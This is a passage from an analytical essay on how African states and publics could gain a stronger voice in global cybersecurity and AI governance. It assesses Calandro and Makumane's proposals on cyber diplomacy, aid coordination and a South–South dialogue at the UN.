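Outside the Dialogue, Africans took eight seats on the new AI for Good Global Commission, with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, as co-chair (Whitehead, 2026, *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission*). With Africans on both the panel and the commission, it would be hard to argue that the UN and similar bodies shut Africa out of AI the way the early expert groups shut it out of cybersecurity.

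### Does capacity at home matter more?

Tombe and Kilungu argue that global governance of AI is necessary but not sufficient, because people experience the harms of AI in a particular country and need institutions there that can enforce rules. One could go further and say that such institutions matter more than a seat in a global forum.

Kenya's experience supports this view. It has taken part in the international network of AI safety institutes, and it was the only African country with all three kinds of safety activity in the Global Index. But during the 2024 protests, networks of accounts spread pro-government hashtags and AI-generated pictures of demonstrators waving Russian flags, to suggest foreign meddling. Tombe and Kilungu attribute this campaign to the state, which also ordered an internet shutdown. Kenya's international standing did little for the protesters, and an independent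 regulator or court might have done more to help them.

The example also complicates Calandro and Rens's account, in which many of those who escape the risks are in the Global North. In Kenya, an African government seems to have imposed the risk on its own citizens, using tools that anyone can get. More African seats at the UN would not do much to protect citizens from their own governments, since governments fill most of those seats.

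In July 2024, African Union members approved a Continental AI Strategy that gives much of the responsibility to national governments, which should develop their own AI strategies and set up independent bodies to enforce the rules. Tombe and Kilungu count at least 13 African countries with a strategy, but the independent bodies do not exist yet. Kenya, Mauritius, Zambia and Egypt have task forces or councils, but these are part of the governments they would have to investigate.

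The strategy's security proposals include technical standards, regulation of advanced AI systems, an annual safety conference and an expert group on peace and security, which the African Union has since appointed. Segun and colleagues welcome the strategy but say it has too few technical measures, such as systems for detecting misinformation. Kayuni (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, surveillance and war crimes in Africa*, adds that the African Union has no specific rules for AI surveillance in armed conflicts, where African forces increasingly use it. The strategy also refers to adopting standards, but adopting standards written by others is only a modest gain if Calandro and Rens are right that power lies with those who write them.

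Money is another obstacle. The African Observatory describes initiatives that start from nothing, run out of funds and collapse, and then the next one has to start from nothing too. It would rather strengthen and connect existing African organisations than create new ones.

A well-run national regulator can punish a ministry that misuses facial recognition or stop a bank from buying untested software. But it cannot easily make a foreign company redesign a model, because a single small market is easy to ignore. African countries would have more leverage if they bargained together. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) warns that, without a binding agreement to treat the continental strategy as their common baseline, African states will keep negotiating one by one with the dominant regulatory blocs.

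## How would he give African states and publics a stronger voice?

Calandro's remedies all concern cybersecurity. In his 2020 essay for EU Cyber Direct, he asked African governments to bring outside experts into their diplomacy and foreign donors to base their aid on local research. In 2023, he and Moliehi Makumane, the former South African negotiator, also proposed that developing countries agree on shared positions before negotiating with everyone else.

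### Bringing outsiders into diplomacy

Most governments conduct cyber diplomacy themselves and consult companies and civil society groups informally. Calandro would include these groups in the diplomatic process. He argues that network operators, CSIRTs, academics and civil society organisations are usually the first to respond to an attack and could also carry out many of the norms. A diplomat negotiating over vulnerability reports could then ask the national CSIRT how many it receives and whether anyone has time to check them. The CSIRT's technicians would also learn what their government had promised.

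Calandro doesn't specify whether these people would join delegations, draft positions or only give advice, so it is hard to tell how much influence they would have. Many countries also have no response team to involve. According to ORF America, only 26 African countries had a national team by late 2022, four more than Calandro had counted two years earlier.

The proposal would do more for experts than for the public. Network operators are mostly companies with commercial interests, and a national CSIRT is often part of the government. They can tell a diplomat what is technically possible, but they don't speak for people who have lost their savings to a fraudster or whose messages the police read. Civil society organisations come closer to speaking for them, though a government would still need a way to hear from people who belong to no organisation. It could hold public consultations or parliamentary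 hearings on its negotiating position, but Calandro proposes neither.

Some governments would rather not hear from outside organisations. A government that has passed laws restricting online speech, as several in southern Africa have, could fill the seats with friendly organisations. At the UN, states began arguing about the role of outside organisations at the second OEWG's preparatory session in June 2021, and they kept arguing after agreeing on rules, according to Makumane and Martynova's *Capacity-building* (2026). The African Group was fairly open on one point, since it wanted a proposed UN fund for cyber capacity building to take donations from companies and foundations, but accepting a company's money is much easier for a government than giving its own critics a seat.

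Civil society groups would also need money and training to take part. Andrea Calderaro argues in *Cyber Accountability Building* that capacity building should include them and industry, because states are no longer the only important actors in cyberspace. EU Cyber Direct has raised the same possibility for the Global Mechanism.

### Changing how aid works

Calandro and Nils Berglund wrote about cyber capacity building in the SADC region in 2019. A year later, Calandro reported that research on the region had found these efforts fragmented, with inconsistent and sometimes adverse outcomes. One donor might pay for a new cybercrime law, for example, while another trains investigators without knowing what powers the law will give them. He wants donors to coordinate their work and apply the principles of development cooperation. He would also include small businesses, universities and non-profits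 in Africa and Europe as partners.

His diagnosis has held up well. Barmpaliou and Pawlak (2025), in *Between Ambition and Pragmatism*, describe a field with more funders, projects and partner countries than before, but also a widening gap between countries with strong and weak cybersecurity. They think specialists in international security, criminal justice and technology waste effort because they work separately and seldom combine what they know. The wider gap doesn't prove that the aid failed, since threats and costs have also grown. But Arteaga (2024), in *EU-AU cyber cooperation*, found similar disorder in Africa, where the EU had helped fund 13 programmes with widely varying objectives and no clear priorities.

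Calandro wants aid to be both better coordinated and closer to local needs, but Arteaga's account also suggests that these aims can conflict. In the traditional donor–recipient model, as Arteaga describes it, the two sides already choose projects according to the recipient's priorities. If dozens of governments each ask for something different, the projects can be poorly coordinated even when each one meets a real need. A donor could learn from local research what Malawi lacks, but not whether to help Malawi or Zambia first. Regional studies such as C3SA's are more useful for that decision because they compare countries using the same method.

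Arteaga proposes that the EU support the African Union's plans for a continental strategy and send officials to share what they learned from integrating Europe's digital market. This would probably make the aid more coherent. It would also give Europeans more influence over its direction, and one of the EU's stated goals for such aid is to bring other countries closer to EU norms and standards.

At the OEWG, the African Group and the Non-Aligned Movement asked for the fund mentioned above and a UN-run portal to match requests for help with offers. Calandro hopes for a fairer relationship with donors, whereas these governments wanted the UN to act as an intermediary so that no single donor could set the terms. States agreed to create the portal but left open how far it would centralise the work.

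Makumane and Martynova think donors and recipients are already harder to tell apart, because countries that used to receive training now provide it. Thailand hosts a centre that trains officials from across Southeast Asia, and Montenegro hosts one for the western Balkans. But according to Barmpaliou and Pawlak, Japan set up the Thai centre, and France and Slovenia launched the one in Montenegro. Similarly, France and Senegal opened a cybersecurity school in Dakar in 2021, mainly for officials from western and central Africa. Countries that host such centres can train their neighbours, but they still depend on foreign partners.

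### A dialogue among developing countries

In a chapter of Delerue, Sukumar and Broeders's *Responsible Behaviour in Cyberspace* (2023), Makumane and Calandro propose a "South–South cooperation cyber dialogue", where developing countries would compare their experiences and prepare joint contributions to the UN talks. They estimate that about 130 of the UN's 193 members are in the Global South.

Almost all of these countries belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, the Group of 77 or both. The Non-Aligned Movement represents them on political questions such as decolonisation, and the Group of 77 promotes their shared economic interests. The two alliances have coordinated their positions through a joint committee since the late 1990s. Makumane and Calandro want the committee to make joint submissions to the OEWG. The committee suits their purposes because they see cybersecurity as a matter of both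 security and development, and each alliance covers one of these.

Makumane and Calandro based the plan partly on statements that regional groups had made at the OEWG about international law, norms and capacity building. The groups agreed with richer countries on much, including the importance of state sovereignty and consensus decision-making, but differed on a few points. The Pacific Islands Forum wanted digital infrastructure that could withstand climate change and disasters, and the Non-Aligned Movement objected to unilateral measures that break international law. They expected that it would take sustained effort to persuade other states to treat these as threats to international security.

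However, their list includes no statements from the African Group or the African Union. African states appear only as members of the Non-Aligned Movement, alongside dozens of governments from other continents. The Pacific Islands Forum, which supplies many of the examples, includes Australia and New Zealand. The analysis is therefore a poor guide to what African governments in particular wanted.

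For the rest of their evidence, Makumane and Calandro invited 11 experts to interviews in May 2022, and five took part. All five were public officials, who spoke anonymously and not on behalf of their countries. Makumane and Calandro warn that so few opinions cannot represent the whole Global South. They report "strong demand" for several features of a dialogue, but they had asked what a "South–South Cyber Dialogue" could contribute, which encourages a favourable answer. They interviewed nobody from outside government, so the study provides little evidence of what the public wants.

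The officials were more informative about problems at home. They said that few people outside specialised departments knew about the UN's norms, and that governments had to decide which department was responsible for cybersecurity, fund it adequately and persuade the rest of the government to take the subject seriously. They also cared about keeping technology available for development. One senior diplomat complained that security discussions turn very quickly to prohibition and control, although the technologies themselves are neutral. A legal adviser thought that countries should publish their policies and laws so that others could predict how they would react to an attack.

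The dialogue would therefore aim mainly to make the norms better known. A country that had worked out which ministry should be in charge could explain to others how it did so. Universities, companies and civil society groups from the Global South could also take part. This aim is modest, and slightly odd for Calandro, who had argued three years earlier that the norms fit African countries badly. But the dialogue would also develop proposals that had failed to win consensus in the first OEWG. This could give the dialogue's members more say over future rules.

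### From votes to agreed text

Makumane and Calandro think developing countries have the numbers to win votes at the UN but find it harder to get their priorities into the final reports. As an example of this voting power, they cite a 2019 resolution on the criminal use of digital technology, which passed in a General Assembly committee by 88 votes to 58, with 34 abstentions. They say the support came mainly from Africa and South Asia. But at least 40 of the Global South's roughly 130 members must have abstained, voted against or stayed away.

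A vote can start a negotiation, but it usually cannot settle the final wording. The resolution that created the OEWG passed with 119 votes in 2018, but the group then worked by consensus. According to Delerue and colleagues, Russia, China and other states had promoted the OEWG, so many developing countries were supporting a process that others had designed.

The cybercrime resolution set up a committee to negotiate a treaty, and the General Assembly adopted the resulting UN Convention against Cybercrime on 24 December 2024. Developing countries' votes helped to produce a global treaty within five years, though this alone doesn't show that the treaty reflects their priorities.

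The proposed fund for capacity building fits Makumane and Calandro's argument better. In the OEWG's last year, the African Group, Brazil, Egypt and others pressed for the fund. The United States, the European Union, Canada and France replied that it might duplicate existing schemes and that the UN was short of money. Members owed the UN $760 million in contributions at the end of 2024. The final report called only for more work on the idea and left the decision to the Global Mechanism, as Makumane and Martynova recount.

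A smaller coalition of 15 states, represented by Argentina, had more success. In early 2024 it proposed that the future permanent forum should have a separate group for capacity building. The OEWG's chair took up the idea, and capacity building became the subject of one of the Global Mechanism's two thematic groups. The coalition probably succeeded because it was asking for meetings, which cost donors little, whereas the fund would have needed their money. A South–South dialogue could help developing countries agree on what to ask for, but it would not make donors more willing to pay.

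### Do developing countries want the same things?

The interviewees doubted that countries in the Global South hold a common position. One senior diplomat described an "absolute plurality" of countries, some with very divergent positions. Makumane and Calandro accept this, and see the differences partly as a reason to share experience.

The argument over the fund exposed deep differences. The African Group welcomed private donations, while Nicaragua feared that companies and the governments behind them would pressure the countries receiving help. Vanuatu, a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, joined the United States and the European Union in questioning whether the fund was worth creating. Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria wanted the OEWG to condemn unilateral measures such as blocking internet addresses or removing apps from online stores. Most African governments have less reason to use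 their influence on that issue.

The Non-Aligned Movement has about 120 member governments, and an alliance that large tends to agree on whatever no member strongly opposes. African priorities could therefore get lost there much as they do at the UN, and human rights would be especially vulnerable. Makumane and Calandro include rights and the rule of law among the dialogue's themes, but the Group of 77's silence on rights at the UN's AI dialogue suggests that the movement might neglect them too.

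African states might do better to agree on a position among themselves before looking for allies. Makumane and Calandro partly provide for this by asking regional organisations to set up their own forums on international cybersecurity. The African Union's 2024 common position on international law shows that African governments can reach such agreement.

### Time and money

A South–South dialogue would also need people to attend it, which would add to the strain on small delegations. They may already struggle to keep up with the Global Mechanism, although its thematic groups meet for only five days a year, partly online (MP-IDSA, *UN Cyber OEWG Ends after Five-Year Run*). Nauru told the Mechanism's first organisational session that it faces the same threats as larger nations with a fraction of their resources, and asked for small delegations to be able to take part effectively (UN, *First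 Organizational Session of the new Global Mechanism*).

Makumane and Calandro's version of the dialogue could be fairly cheap. They suggest using existing bodies, holding events alongside UN sessions and starting with measures countries can take immediately. They also note that regional groups made more submissions after the pandemic moved the OEWG's meetings online. But they don't name a host or a funder. If European governments paid, they would have some influence over the agenda, which the dialogue is meant to prevent.

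Nobody appears to have set up the dialogue, although diplomats could be holding such meetings informally without announcing them. The closest event linked to Calandro is the 2022 meeting in Pretoria that he helped to moderate and where Makumane spoke. It brought together more than 60 people from governments, universities, companies and civil society groups in southern Africa. But it covered only one region, and the Dutch foreign ministry organised it jointly with South Africa's, in partnership with Research ICT Africa and the American think tank ORF America.

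Participants at the Pretoria meeting suggested that southern African countries start with the norms on human rights, cooperation against cybercrime and terrorism, and the protection of critical infrastructure. Calandro had considered the first two a particularly poor fit for Africa, so this discussion among people from the region led to different priorities from his. ORF America's summary doesn't record how many participants agreed.

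Participants at the meeting also heard about cooperation that did not need a new diplomatic forum. The response teams of Botswana and Malawi had agreed to share information about threats, and Mauritius had launched an open-source platform for exchanging it in real time.

### What have similar schemes achieved?

Outside support can help train diplomats. Officials from the SADC region have taken a five-day online course on cyber diplomacy, law and norms, according to Cybil Portal's *Capacity building for Southern African states on international cyber diplomacy*. But officials would still need money to fly to New York and stay for a week of meetings.

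The Women in Cyber Fellowship has trained more than 120 women from 55 small, developing or underrepresented states and supported their attendance at UN negotiations as part of their national delegations, according to GFCE's *Women in International Security and Cyberspace Fellowship*. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, reported that 40 fellows spent four days in New York studying the norms, international law and negotiation before the OEWG's final session in July 2025. Botswana was among the delegations that praised the fellowship.

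Women made 37% of the interventions at the second OEWG's first session in 2021 and 53% at its last. (UNIDIR, citing the Australian delegation, puts the final figure at 54%.) GFCE, which helps to run the fellowship, credits it with much of the increase. That is plausible, since the fellowship brought dozens more women to the talks, but governments may also have been appointing more women for other reasons. The figures also cover women from rich and poor countries alike, and they don't measure whether anyone adopted the women's proposals. Still, they suggest that paying for travel and training can change who speaks at the UN within a few years.

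The fellowship also depends on the kind of foreign funding that a South–South dialogue would try to avoid. GFCE lists seven sponsors, all rich Western countries, including the United States. The sponsors that UNIDIR names for the 2025 group include the other six and an EU institute, but not the United States. The fellowship helped diplomats from developing countries take part in the OEWG talks. But at the final session, the United States and France cited existing sponsorship programmes such as the fellowship as a reason to doubt the need for a UN fund, which the African Group had asked for.
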